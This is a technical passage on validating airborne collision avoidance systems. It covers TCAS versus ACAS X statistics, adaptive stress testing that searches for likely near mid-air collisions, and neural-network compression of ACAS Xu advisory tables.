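A risk ratio of 0.1 means that a tenth of the original risk remains. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS reduces the risk by a factor of about 8 (a risk ratio of about 0.125) if one aircraft has it, and by a factor of about 62 (about 0.016) if both have it and both pilots respond.

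Some of the remaining NMACs are unresolved, meaning they would have happened even without the system. Others are induced, meaning the aircraft would have passed safely if the system had not intervened.

Three further measures concern the burden on pilots and controllers. The alert rate is how often the system issues advisories, the reversal rate is how often it tells a pilot to go one way and then the other, and the altitude-crossing rate is how often the aircraft cross in altitude. Pilots dislike these crossings because they can mean climbing towards an aircraft above them.

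P(NMAC) is conditional on an encounter, so engineers cannot compare it directly with the FAA's limits on failures per flight hour. They first have to multiply it by the number of encounters per flight hour. If an aircraft had one encounter every 1,000 hours (an invented figure), a P(NMAC) of 1.744 × 10⁻⁴ would mean one NMAC in about 5.7 million hours. In airspace with twice as many encounters, the hourly rate would double even though P(NMAC) stayed the same. Most NMACs also do not become collisions, and Katz and colleagues put the chance that one does at less than 10%.

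### Reducing the number of runs

NMACs are rare even within encounters. When each simulated encounter counts equally, the relative error of the estimate of P(NMAC) is roughly 1/√k, where k is the number of NMACs observed. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 NMACs, which takes about a million simulated encounters if P(NMAC) is 1 in 10,000.

Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing dangerous encounters more often than the encounter model would, and then giving each one less weight:

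P(NMAC) ≈ (1/N) Σ wᵢIᵢ, where wᵢ = p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

N is the number of runs, and Iᵢ is 1 if encounter xᵢ ends in an NMAC and 0 otherwise. The encounter model draws xᵢ with probability p(xᵢ), and the biased sampler draws it with probability q(xᵢ).

Suppose 1 encounter in 1,000 starts with the aircraft on nearly intersecting paths, a tenth of these end in an NMAC, and no other encounters do. P(NMAC) is then 1 in 10,000. If the sampler draws half of its encounters from this group, each of those has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 2,000 runs, about 100 will end in an NMAC, and the estimate is 100 × 0.002/2,000, which is again 1 in 10,000. Without this oversampling, the same precision would take about a million runs.

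The saving depends on knowing which kind of encounter is dangerous. In this example, an encounter of the other kind has a weight of about 2, so a single unexpected NMAC there would count as much as 1,000 of the expected ones. This matters in practice because induced NMACs accounted for about half of the remaining risk with either system in the tests that Holland and colleagues reported in 2013. A sampler that drew only encounters already heading for an NMAC would miss all of them. Katz and colleagues say choosing a good sampling distribution can be difficult, and describe the cross-entropy method, which adapts the distribution over several rounds.

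### ACAS X compared with TCAS

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2020) reproduces results that the FAA presented to RTCA, the American standards body that accepted ACAS X in September 2018. The results are for a development version of ACAS Xa. The first three rows below are based on encounter sets used to measure safety, and the others are based on recorded traffic.

| Measure | Encounters | TCAS | ACAS Xa | Reduction |
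|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(NMAC), US encounter model | 5,956,128 | 2.179 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.744 × 10⁻⁴ | 20.0% |
| P(NMAC), SAVAL set | 75,173,906 | 4.361 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.627 × 10⁻⁴ | 16.8% |
| P(NMAC), SA01 set | 100,000 | 4.106 × 10⁻² | 1.873 × 10⁻² | 54.4% |
| Alerts, counted by aircraft | 293,101 | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52.0% |
| Altitude crossings | 293,101 | 3,196 | 1,582 | 50.5% |
| Reversals | 293,101 | 1,029 | 556 | 46.0% |

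For the first row, the ratio is 1.744/2.179 = 0.800, a reduction of 20.0%. Lee and colleagues report a reduction of 19.57%, and rounding in the two probabilities is too small to explain the difference.

It is small compared with the sampling error, however. If the samples were unweighted, the probabilities correspond to about 1,298 NMACs with TCAS and 1,039 with ACAS Xa. Treating the two counts as independent, the relative standard error of the ratio is

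√(1/1,298 + 1/1,039) ≈ 0.042.

The 95% interval for the ratio then runs from about 0.74 to 0.87, so the true reduction could be between 13% and 26%. If both systems were tested on the same encounters, some of the error cancels and the interval is narrower. This calculation does not apply if the samples were weighted. On the same assumptions, the much larger SAVAL set gives a reduction of about 15% to 18%.

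These intervals account only for random sampling error. The 54% reduction on the SA01 set, where encounters were about 100 times more likely to end in an NMAC, shows how much the result depends on which encounters the engineers choose.

The alert figures favour ACAS X because they come from recorded encounters in which TCAS had issued an advisory in service, so they include few situations in which only ACAS X would alert. But a European evaluation also found a large reduction in alerts, of about 60%. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report*, from the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, used simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. NMACs fell by 16% to 24% when pilots followed their advisories, and by 47% when one pilot did not.

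ACAS X made fewer reversals because it issued about half as many alerts. The share of alerts that it reversed was slightly higher, at 0.46% against 0.41%.

### Retuning the costs

Alerting earlier gives pilots more time to move apart but also produces more alerts about aircraft that would have passed safely. Holland and colleagues report that more than 80% of recorded TCAS alerts occurred during normal operations. About half of all alerts came from aircraft using visual separation and passing 500 feet apart vertically. Pilots who receive many such alerts may come to distrust the system.

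Over 15 months, the developers went through nine versions of the ACAS X logic. They ran each one through the encounter models and the recorded encounters, compared it with TCAS, then changed the penalties and recomputed the table for the next version. The first version had nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one encounter, it reversed its advisory ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The developers raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for any further one infinite. By the ninth version, ACAS X reversed its advisories about two-thirds less often than TCAS.

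The early versions also issued fewer alerts than TCAS overall but more disruptive ones, which tell a pilot to start climbing or descending. The developers raised the general penalty for alerting and added another that grew with the difference between the aircraft's current vertical speed and the advised one. Disruptive alerts fell to 28% below the TCAS level, but ACAS X strengthened its advisories 6% more often than TCAS because it now issued a gentle instruction first.

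The ninth version had a risk ratio of 1.48%, which is 59% lower than the 3.60% for TCAS. In the later comparison, the advantage on the two largest encounter sets was 17% to 20%. Because the software versions and encounter sets differ, these figures don't show whether further tuning gave up some safety for fewer alerts. However, Lee and colleagues found that later alerting sometimes makes ACAS X perform worse when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

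The repeated tests show that the changes worked on the recorded encounters used in development. But the developers used the same recordings to find problems and to measure the improvement, so part of the gain may be specific to those recordings. EASA's ban on overlap between training and test data addresses the same problem in learned components.

Situations missing from the model also caused problems. The version that Kochenderfer and colleagues described in 2012 issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS on approaches to parallel runways, because the designers had not modelled these approaches when they optimised the table. The solution was a separate table, ACAS Xo, for such operations. Katz and colleagues report that a later nine-month trial in real traffic led to changes in the traffic alerts and tracking software.

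### Pilots and altimeters

The standard pilot model always obeys. To allow for pilots who don't, validation studies commonly use the formula

P(NMAC) = R · P₁₀₀ + (1 − R) · P₀,

where R is the probability of a response, P₁₀₀ is P(NMAC) when both pilots respond, and P₀ is P(NMAC) when one of them never does. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* notes that this leaves out encounters in which neither responds.

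The effect can be estimated from the TCAS risk ratios of 1.6% and 12.5% by treating an aircraft whose pilot ignores advisories as one without TCAS. If pilots respond 90% of the time, the combined risk ratio is about 2.7%. Recordings from large American airports suggest that pilots respond only 62% of the time when the first advisory is to climb or descend, which would raise the risk ratio to about 5.8%. That is more than three times the ratio for perfect compliance, whereas replacing TCAS with ACAS X removes about a fifth of the risk in the first comparison above. The Dutch study also found in its own simulations that pilots' failure to respond affects the risk far more than the choice between the two systems.

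The study also found that the usual treatment of altimeter errors can underestimate P(NMAC). Engineers typically simulate each encounter once without the error, then add the error to the final vertical distance between the aircraft. But a small error at the start can trigger a different series of advisories and change the outcome. When the study included the errors in the simulation itself, P(NMAC) was often higher, and the usual method underestimated it more for ACAS Xa than for TCAS. One possible explanation is that the developers had tuned ACAS Xa against the flawed estimates. The study used artificial encounters at a single altitude and a development version of ACAS Xa, so its results don't overturn the overall comparison, but they are a reason to repeat that comparison with errors included from the start.

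### Drones and helicopters

Katz and colleagues write that TCAS was still the mandated system in 2025, and they expect it to remain in use well after ACAS X arrives. They also see a need to extend protection to other aircraft. In January 2025, a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington. TCAS worked as intended, but Katz and colleagues argue that the accident shows the need for ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters and other rotorcraft.

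ACAS Xu is for larger drones, and ACAS sXu is for smaller ones. Many drones cannot climb as fast as an airliner, so these versions use lower vertical speeds and also issue advisories to turn. These changes require new tables that include the aircraft's bearing, heading and horizontal speed. For small drones, researchers have proposed a smaller NMAC volume, since the usual 500 by 100 feet reflects the size of crewed aircraft.

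The original radar data contained few drones, if any. Kochenderfer and colleagues warned in 2008 that their encounter model would suit drones only if controllers handled them like other aircraft and the drones responded in the same way. Researchers have since built separate models for small drones, air ambulance helicopters and other types of aircraft.

The pilot model has to change as well. In a presentation on ACAS Xr, NASA described simulations of about 7 million encounters between uncrewed cargo aircraft and recorded traffic, with a pilot model that could take up to 19 seconds to respond to a first alert. If the first alert came 25 seconds before the aircraft met, a pilot who took 19 seconds to respond could climb only about 80 feet at the simulated limit of 1,000 feet per minute, so the system has to alert much earlier.

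There is little air taxi traffic to record, so one group of researchers built an encounter model from experts' judgements of which encounters seemed realistic. Any P(NMAC) calculated from the model depends on those judgements.

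## ACAS X: searching for the most likely collisions

Random sampling estimates how often ACAS X fails, but it produces few failures to study and may miss the most likely ones. While the FAA was developing ACAS X, researchers on its validation team also used adaptive stress testing (AST), which applies reinforcement learning to search for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a chosen failure. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced the method in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015) and tried it on an early ACAS X prototype.

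The search targets likely failures because a simulator can nearly always produce some failure. For example, if a pilot dives at the last second into an aircraft passing safely below, no collision avoidance system could prevent the collision. Engineers learn more from a failure that requires only ordinary flying.

### The search as a series of decisions

A simulated encounter moves forward one second at a time. At each step t, the state sₜ contains everything that affects what happens next, including the aircraft's positions and speeds and the internal memory of their collision avoidance systems. A random disturbance xₜ then acts on that state. In the ACAS X experiments, the only disturbances were manoeuvres the pilots chose themselves, such as a turn or a change in vertical speed. The sensors, the pilots' responses to advisories and the motion of the aircraft followed fixed rules.

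In ordinary simulation, a program draws each disturbance from the encounter model, with probability p(xₜ | sₜ). In AST, the search algorithm chooses the disturbance instead. ACAS X reacts as it normally would, the aircraft move, and the algorithm chooses again. Its goal is to find the disturbances that

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ), provided that the encounter ends in an NMAC.

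This is a sequential decision problem, and it is a Markov decision process if the next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. AST uses this framework to choose pilots' manoeuvres that cause a collision, while the designers of ACAS X used it to compute their table of advisories for avoiding collisions.

### The reward

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward to maximise. AST gives one at every step:

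- R_E, a constant of zero or more, if the run ends in an NMAC
- −d, where d is the distance between the aircraft at their closest, if the run ends safely
- log p(xₜ | sₜ) at every step before the end

The rewards use logarithms because reinforcement learning adds rewards, while the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Since log(a × b) = log a + log b, the step rewards add up to the logarithm of the sequence's probability. A larger probability has a larger logarithm, so among runs that end in an NMAC, the one with the highest total reward is the most probable.

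In a toy example with four steps, at each step a pilot flies steadily with probability 0.9, begins a gentle descent with probability 0.08, or dives suddenly with probability 0.0001. Other manoeuvres make up the rest. R_E is 0, and d is in feet.

| Path | Probability | Sum of logs | Outcome | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady three times, then a sudden dive | 0.9³ × 0.0001 = 0.000073 | −9.53 | NMAC | −9.53 |
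| Gentle descent three times, then steady | 0.08³ × 0.9 = 0.00046 | −7.68 | NMAC | −7.68 |
| Steady four times | 0.9⁴ = 0.66 | −0.42 | Aircraft pass 600 feet apart | −600.42 |

The second path has the highest score. It is about six times as likely as the first, even though it contains three unusual steps and the first contains only one. The third path is by far the most probable, but the penalty for ending safely puts it last. The penalty ranks safe paths below collisions only if the gap between R_E and −d is large enough. If the aircraft had passed 5 feet apart and the program had still counted that as safe, the third path would have had the highest score, −5.42.

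In the first version of the reward, every safe run received a penalty of minus infinity. The algorithm could not distinguish a close pass from a wide one, so until it found an NMAC it did little more than sample at random. Lee and colleagues replaced the infinite penalty with the miss distance, which guides the search towards encounters where the aircraft pass closer together. Once the search has found an NMAC, the distance no longer matters and the search looks for a more probable one.

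### Tree search over random seeds

Many reinforcement learning methods require reading the simulator's state, or at least returning to a promising state to try something else. The researchers could do neither directly, because the FAA had supplied ACAS X as a compiled program with internal memory they could not access.

They solved this by controlling the simulator's random numbers. A computer generates these from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. At each step, AST chooses a seed instead of a manoeuvre. Seed 17 might make one pilot turn gently left, and seed 18 might make the other descend. To return to the situation after step 12, the program resets the simulator and replays the first 12 seeds. This restores everything, including the hidden memory of ACAS X, so the list of seeds can represent the state.

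Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm best known from programs that play the board game Go, chooses the seeds. The starting situation is the root of the tree, each branch is a seed, and each node is the situation that a particular list of seeds produces.

1. At each node, the algorithm either tries a new seed or reuses an old one. After N visits to the node, it allows about kNᵅ different seeds. With the researchers' settings of k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, that is about 25 seeds after 100 visits. Without a limit, it could try a new seed every time and never learn which ones were promising.
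2. When it reuses a seed, it picks the one with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n), where Q is the average total reward that followed the seed, n is the number of times the algorithm has tried it, and c was set to 100.
3. When it reaches a situation that is not yet in the tree, it adds a node there and finishes the encounter with random seeds. These produce manoeuvres as often as the encounter model would.
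4. It adds up the rewards and updates Q for each seed in the tree that it used on the way.

The square root in step 2 is a bonus that favours seeds the algorithm has rarely tried. Suppose that, at a node with 100 visits, one seed has an average reward of −900 after 40 tries and another has −950 after 4 tries. The first scores −900 + 34 = −866 and the second −950 + 107 = −843, so the algorithm tries the second again. The second seed's bonus shrinks with further tries, and if its average stays low, the algorithm goes back to the first.

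The program keeps track of the best complete run throughout the search and returns that run's list of seeds at the end. Engineers can replay the list to reproduce exactly the same failure.

Consecutive seeds, such as 17 and 18, may produce unrelated manoeuvres, so success with one gives no reason to try the other. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) notes that AST in general needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario and can settle on a failure that is only locally optimal. AST also cannot show that a system is safe, because when a search returns no NMAC, either none was possible from that starting position or the algorithm missed it.

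### NMACs with two and three aircraft

Lee and colleagues drew 100 two-aircraft starting situations from the encounter model, using a procedure that favours situations likely to lead to an NMAC. They searched each one with 2,000 simulated runs and found an NMAC in 18 of them. They also searched 100 situations in which three aircraft started evenly spaced on a circle and flew towards its centre, where they would meet after about 40 seconds if nobody intervened. Using 1,000 runs for each of these, they found an NMAC in 25.

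In a separate comparison on a laptop, tree search and plain random sampling ran for the same computing time on 100 two-aircraft situations. Tree search found more near mid-air collisions (NMACs) the longer it ran, while random sampling found none.

The 18% and 25% figures are success rates for the search, not the probability that ACAS X fails in an encounter, because the algorithm chose the pilots' manoeuvres to cause an NMAC and one success in 2,000 runs was enough to count. For comparison, a later version of ACAS Xa had an NMAC in about 1 in 5,700 encounters drawn from the US encounter model. The difference between the 18% and 25% rates also doesn't measure how much riskier a third aircraft makes an encounter, because the starting situations and the number of runs differed.

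The researchers sorted the two-aircraft failures into groups by hand. In one group, the aircraft crossed in altitude after ACAS X had issued an advisory but before the pilots responded. In one encounter from this group, ACAS X issued a climb advisory to the first pilot while that aircraft was above the other. During the pilot's 5-second response delay, the aircraft descended past the other, so the climb began from below and brought the two back together. ACAS X then reversed the advisory, but the pilot needed another 3 seconds to respond, and the NMAC occurred 36 seconds into the encounter. Both aircraft had also been turning towards each other, which left less time. Lee and colleagues found that NMACs typically resulted from such combinations of factors rather than from a single cause.

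In other encounters, one aircraft turned at about 1.5 times the standard rate while the other descended fast, or a pilot accelerated the wrong way before obeying an advisory. In still others, two aircraft were about to pass at different altitudes when one suddenly climbed or dived towards the other.

The most important finding came from the three-aircraft searches. Aircraft with collision avoidance systems coordinate in pairs. According to Katz and colleagues, the aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses first and instructs the other not to climb or not to descend. With three aircraft, these instructions can conflict. If A must pass above B, B above C, and C above A, each aircraft has to climb to avoid one neighbour and descend to avoid the other.

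Normally only one aircraft receives conflicting messages. It stays level and the others go around it. In the encounters that AST found, all three aircraft received conflicting messages, and ACAS X instructed them all to keep the same vertical speed. They did so and flew towards one another with no vertical separation. In another three-aircraft encounter, the middle aircraft had one intruder below it and another descending from above. ACAS X instructed it to escape by crossing the altitude of one of the intruders, but an NMAC followed. Lee and colleagues called this a somewhat unfair test, because preventing the NMAC would probably have required action much earlier.

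### Searching for differences from TCAS

The FAA also needed to know whether ACAS X failed in situations that TCAS would have handled. One could search for ACAS X failures and replay each one with TCAS, but many would turn out to defeat both systems. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, instead ran two simulators side by side, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, and used the same seeds for both. The combined reward is

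R = (R_E or −d for ACAS X) − (R_E or −d for TCAS) + the log-probabilities of both runs.

The search gives its highest score to encounters in which ACAS X has a near mid-air collision (NMAC), TCAS keeps the aircraft far apart, and neither run involves improbable flying. The existing search algorithm still works because two simulators that take the same seed behave like one larger simulator.

Sharing seeds only partly controls the comparison. Once the systems issue different advisories, the aircraft are in different states, and the same seed can produce different manoeuvres. Part of the difference in outcome may therefore come from what the pilots happened to do next.

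The researchers searched 2,700 two-aircraft situations. Each search ran 3,000 iterations and took three hours on one processor. They kept the ten best paths from each search, or 27,000 in all. In 28 of these, ACAS X had an NMAC that TCAS avoided. Lee and colleagues later searched for the opposite case and found 39 paths in which only TCAS had an NMAC.

They report this as 39.3% more NMACs for TCAS and find it reassuring that the result agrees with the random simulations. But paths from the same search can be close variants of one another, so it is safer to count starting situations. The 28 ACAS X paths came from 10 situations and the 39 TCAS paths from 22. If neither system were more prone to such failures, and the situations were independent, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur about 5% of the time. As a measure of risk, the result adds little to the millions of random encounters,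 and the individual failures are more useful.

In one of them, each aircraft was moving vertically towards the other at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X issued advisories for both pilots to level off. The aircraft closed by about 700 feet in the 5 seconds before the pilots responded, and then crossed in altitude. ACAS X then strengthened its advisories in the same directions as before, which now brought the aircraft together. In the same encounter with TCAS, the system issued no advisory and the aircraft passed without an NMAC.

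In a second encounter, the aircraft turned towards each other and ACAS X issued its advisories 9 seconds before the NMAC. After the pilots' delay, 4 seconds remained. At the standard acceleration of a quarter of g, an aircraft in level flight can climb or descend only about 60 feet in that time. In the same encounter, TCAS issued its advisories earlier and prevented the NMAC.

TCAS failures often involved a late first advisory followed by a reversal. In one case, the aircraft approached almost head-on at the same altitude, and TCAS issued its advisories just as they crossed. By the time the pilots responded, the advised directions were wrong. TCAS reversed them, the aircraft crossed again before the pilots could react, and the NMAC occurred at the third crossing. ACAS X chose directions slightly earlier and kept to them. Lee and colleagues suggest that its better tracking of the other aircraft's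 altitude, which it receives in 25-foot increments, may have helped.

### What happened to each failure

The researchers reported their findings to the ACAS X developers, who used them to guide development and assess the remaining risk.

| Failure with ACAS X | Assessment or response |
|---|---|
| All three aircraft receive conflicting coordination messages | Known fault, very rare but important; the TCAS and ACAS X teams were both working on it |
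| An aircraft has intruders above and below | Unclear whether any satisfactory solution exists |
| Aircraft cross in altitude before the pilots respond | Reported to the developers, with no specific change described |
| One aircraft turns fast while the other descends fast | Very unlikely in operation |
| A pilot first manoeuvres against the advisory | Very rare; ACAS X resolves most such cases, and the developers already knew of the problem |
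| A pilot suddenly climbs or dives towards the other aircraft | Extremely rare; earlier intervention would help but would cause more alerts |
| Aircraft have high vertical speeds, and TCAS does better | Rare; a cost of the later alerting that reduces unnecessary alerts |
| Aircraft turn towards each other, and TCAS does better | Very rare; unclear how the aircraft would have reached their starting positions |

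Only the coordination fault clearly led to work on a correction, and the published searches do not show whether the correction worked. The three-aircraft searches used version 0.8.5 of the ACAS X software. The comparison with TCAS used the later version 0.10.3, but with only two aircraft, so the fault could not have appeared. According to Katz and colleagues, ACAS X now handles several intruders by working out the expected result of each advisory against each intruder, then choosing the advisory whose worst result is the least bad. This lets each aircraft weigh its intruders sensibly, but it does not alone guarantee that three pairwise agreements will be compatible.

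For most of the other failures, the developers had to weigh the remaining risk against the extra alerts that earlier intervention would cause. Accepting a failure on those grounds is reasonable if it really is rare.

### How well the claim of rarity holds up

Lee and colleagues judged rarity by operational experience and by the likelihood of each path in the encounter model. That likelihood is hard to interpret because turn rates and vertical speeds are continuous, so the program multiplies probability densities instead of probabilities. For the 36-second encounter in which the aircraft crossed before the pilot responded, the likelihood was 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, but this is not the probability of such an encounter. The researchers treat the likelihood as a relative measure, though a 36-step path is not strictly comparable with a 48-step path because it multiplies fewer densities.

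Koren and colleagues point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of every other failure. The bound holds only if the search has found the true maximum, and it applies to individual paths, so their total probability can be much higher. If the most likely path had a probability of one in a million, 10,000 others at one in 10 million each would add up to one in 1,000.

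More importantly, the simulator could produce only some kinds of failure. Its pilots always obeyed advisories, responding after exactly 5 seconds to the first and 3 seconds to later ones. Its sensors had no noise, although the official safety evaluations included sensor noise and altimeter errors. The search could therefore cause an NMAC only through the pilots' own manoeuvres, which may be why so many of the failures it found involve extreme flying.

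Some of these encounters could be much less extreme if the pilots respond slowly. Suppose two aircraft are closing vertically at 1,000 feet per minute when the advisory arrives. If the pilots take 5 seconds to respond, the aircraft close by 83 feet in that time, so they will cross before the response only if they were within 83 feet of each other in altitude when the advisory arrived. If the pilots take 10 seconds, the limit is 167 feet, and roughly twice as many encounters could have the aircraft cross before the pilots respond.

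The search would also have ranked its failures differently if response times had been random. If one pilot in ten took 10 seconds to respond, a slow response would lower an encounter's log-likelihood by only 2.3 (from log 0.1), compared with 9.2 for the sudden dive in the toy example. The most likely failure might then have been an ordinary encounter with a slow pilot. The designers of ACAS X did use random delays when they computed the advisory table. Lee and colleagues mention random pilot responses and sensor errors as possible future additions to the search.

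Perfect compliance is the least realistic assumption, because pilots followed only 62% of initial advisories to climb or descend in the recordings from large American airports. In the AST simulations, a pilot could fly against an advisory, as one crew did over Überlingen, but only for a few seconds before complying. The later comparison with TCAS also strongly penalized heavy acceleration against an advisory, so that the search would find something new. Current procedures do make a repeat of Überlingen less likely. According to Katz and colleagues, pilots must give an advisory priority over a controller's instruction, and controllers must stop directing an aircraft once they know it is responding to an advisory.

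However, the simulator left out traffic alerts. A pilot who has received one is less likely to dive towards the other aircraft, so sudden manoeuvres are probably even rarer than the encounter model implies. The claim of rarity is therefore fairly convincing for failures that require such manoeuvres. It is weaker for crossings during the response delay, because the experiments held the most important variable fixed.

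### A trajectory predictor at GE Aviation

In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) applied AST to a different kind of conventional software. A flight management system guides an airliner along its route, and its trajectory predictor turns a list of waypoints into a detailed path of straight lines and curved turns. GE Aviation was still developing the version they tested.

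The researchers looked for turns whose stated length was inconsistent with their radius and angle. An arc's length equals its radius times its angle in radians, so a 90-degree turn with a radius of 3 nautical miles should be about 4.7 nautical miles long. They counted a failure whenever the predictor's stated length differed from the calculated length by more than 10 feet.

AST had to change for this task because the predictor takes in a complete flight plan rather than reacting step by step. The researchers treated each waypoint as a step and ran the predictor only after the search had built a whole plan between San Francisco and Los Angeles. The seeds determined the direction and distance to each waypoint and the wind there. Experts set the typical distances and directions, and the wind model came from weather data.

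They also changed the reward. A plan received log p − d if it caused no failure and 100 × (log p − d) if it did, where p is the probability of the plan and

d = 100 × log(10 / largest mismatch in feet).

The value of d is zero at a mismatch of 10 feet and about −461 at 1,000 feet. A larger error therefore produces a larger reward, whereas in the ACAS X searches every NMAC counted the same.

The formula has the odd side effect of steering the search towards severe failures and away from slight ones. If log p is −150, a mismatch of 1,000 feet scores about +31,000, but a mismatch of 20 feet scores about −8,100, far worse than the −219 for a harmless mismatch of 5 feet.

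The researchers compared AST with three other methods and allowed each one 5,000 runs of the predictor.

| Method | Failures | Run with the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| AST with tree search | 4,394 | 61 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 |
| Random flight plans | 5 | 128 |
| Random selection from a database of real routes | 0 | None |

AST also found more probable failures than random sampling did, by a factor of 13 on the researchers' measure. Their formula for this measure is a ratio of logarithms, but the value they give for the cross-entropy method, 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁶¹, looks like a ratio of probabilities.

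The 4,394 failures represent fewer distinct faults, because once AST finds a failure, it looks for likelier versions of it. Moss and colleagues note that some cases differ only slightly. Many came from plans that listed the same waypoint twice in a row. Certain failures that only AST found were more interesting because they involved two waypoints that were close together but not identical. In one example, the waypoints were 486 feet apart, and the predicted turn ran about 3 nautical miles past its intended end.

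It is unclear how much these failures matter in service. The real routes produced none, and waypoints in the random plans were an average of 50 nautical miles apart, so two waypoints within 500 feet of each other would be unusual. A full assessment would require running each case through the complete flight management system, with a simulated aircraft and guidance, to see whether a later stage corrected the error. The researchers passed the failures to GE's engineers for analysis, but the study does not describe a correction or a second test. Its main practical result is that AST found problems that GE's usual development method, checking routes from a navigation database, did not find in the same number of runs.

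### Later uses of the method

NASA and Johns Hopkins researchers also applied AST to a prototype of ACAS sXu, the version for small drones. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, presented in January 2022, Lipkis, Lee and colleagues looked for cases in which two aircraft came within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically. They replaced tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to choose the disturbances, and found that it performed significantly better. They also argue that AST suits independent testing, because random simulation often needs experts to aim it at suspected weaknesses, which is a poor way to find problems that nobody suspects.

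No new aviation studies using AST appear to have been published since the start of 2025. In that year, Katz and colleagues treated it as an established technique that had spread to self-driving cars and large language models, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ships. Recent aviation research has used other kinds of search. For example, *AutoODD* (2025) uses a Bayesian method to look for combinations of weather, lighting and background in which a camera-based system fails to detect other aircraft.

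## Neural networks in place of collision-avoidance tables

The table for airliners has five inputs. The table of turn advisories for ACAS Xu, the version for larger drones, needs seven: the distance to the intruder, the intruder's bearing and heading, the speed of each aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Every added input multiplies the number of entries. Dynamic programming produced a table of hundreds of gigabytes for the turns alone, but engineers wanted something under about 120 megabytes that could run on older certified computers.

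In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained neural networks to reproduce the table in a few megabytes. The networks are research prototypes, since, according to Katz and colleagues, the ACAS X logic that regulators have accepted comes from dynamic programming. They are still useful test cases because they are small and engineers can compare their outputs with a table of intended answers.

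### From gigabytes to megabytes

Engineers first shrank the table by a factor of 180 by removing points where the values change smoothly. That left 120 million points, each with a separate score for five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. At 4 bytes per score, the 600 million scores take 2.4 gigabytes. Modern hardware can hold that easily, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive.

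The first network had about 600,000 parameters and took up 2.4 megabytes, a thousandth of the table's size, but it was 50 times slower than a table lookup. ACAS Xu may have to evaluate hundreds of states every second when many intruders are nearby, so Julian and colleagues split the task among 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of nine values of time to loss of vertical separation and five previous advisories. Each network has about 11,000 parameters, and only one runs for any given state, which made the array slightly faster than the table.

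### How a small error becomes a wrong advisory

Suppose the table gives a weak left turn an expected cost of 10.0 and a weak right turn 10.4, and a network estimates them at 10.3 and 10.1. Each estimate is off by only 0.3, but the right turn now has the lower cost, so the drone turns right instead of left. Errors of this size are ordinary. The first network's typical (root mean square) error was 0.923, on costs with a standard deviation of about 18.

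Julian and colleagues ran that network on every point of the table and found that its advisory differed from the table's at 2.02% of them, or about 2.4 million. Many of these differences may be harmless because the two advisories were almost equally good. With an intruder straight ahead, for example, turning left may be as good as turning right. But a drone that alternates between the two will fly roughly straight ahead, so a difference that is harmless for one second can matter over several.

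The researchers changed the training penalty to preserve the order of the advisories. The new penalty was larger when the network underrated the best advisory or overrated another. The network reproduced 72% to 74% of the table's turn advisories with the ordinary penalty and 90% to 94% with the new one.

The 45 small networks needed two further corrections, which the researchers tested on 10 million simulated encounters.

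| Version | P(NMAC) | Encounters with a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.70% |
| First 45 networks | 1.846 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.75% |
| After the first correction | 1.564 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.35% |
| After both corrections | 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.14% |

The first correction dealt with a penalty in the table for ending an alert while the aircraft are still on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. The penalty creates a sharp step in the scores, which a small network reproduces badly. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and added it back to the network's output with a formula.

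The second problem was a side effect of the new training penalty, which had widened the gap between the scores of the best advisory and the next best. ACAS Xu adjusts the scores during flight, for instance to stop a strong turn from ending too early. With the wider gap, these adjustments no longer changed the network's choice when they should have. To address this, the researchers included the adjustments when working out which advisory the network should learn to prefer.

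With every encounter weighted equally, the first 45 networks had 1,846 near mid-air collisions (NMACs) and the table had 1,472, a gap too large to be chance. The final networks had 1,451, a difference from the table small enough to be chance, but they still reversed their advisories more often than the table did.

### What different tests can establish

Average results from simulation don't rule out a dangerous error in a particular situation. Researchers have used three kinds of test to look for such errors more systematically.

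| Test | What a pass establishes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the network with the table at every point | Both give the same advisory at those points | The network may err between points, or the table may be wrong |
| Prove a property over a region of inputs | No input in the region produces a forbidden output | Danger may arise outside the region, or from a series of permitted outputs |
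| Analyse whole encounters in a closed loop | No NMAC occurs under the assumed flight conditions | Real flights may break the assumptions, for example if the intruder turns |

### Proving properties with Reluplex

The second approach became practical for these networks in 2017, when Guy Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented the *Reluplex* algorithm, which can prove a statement about every input in a continuous region, including those between table points.

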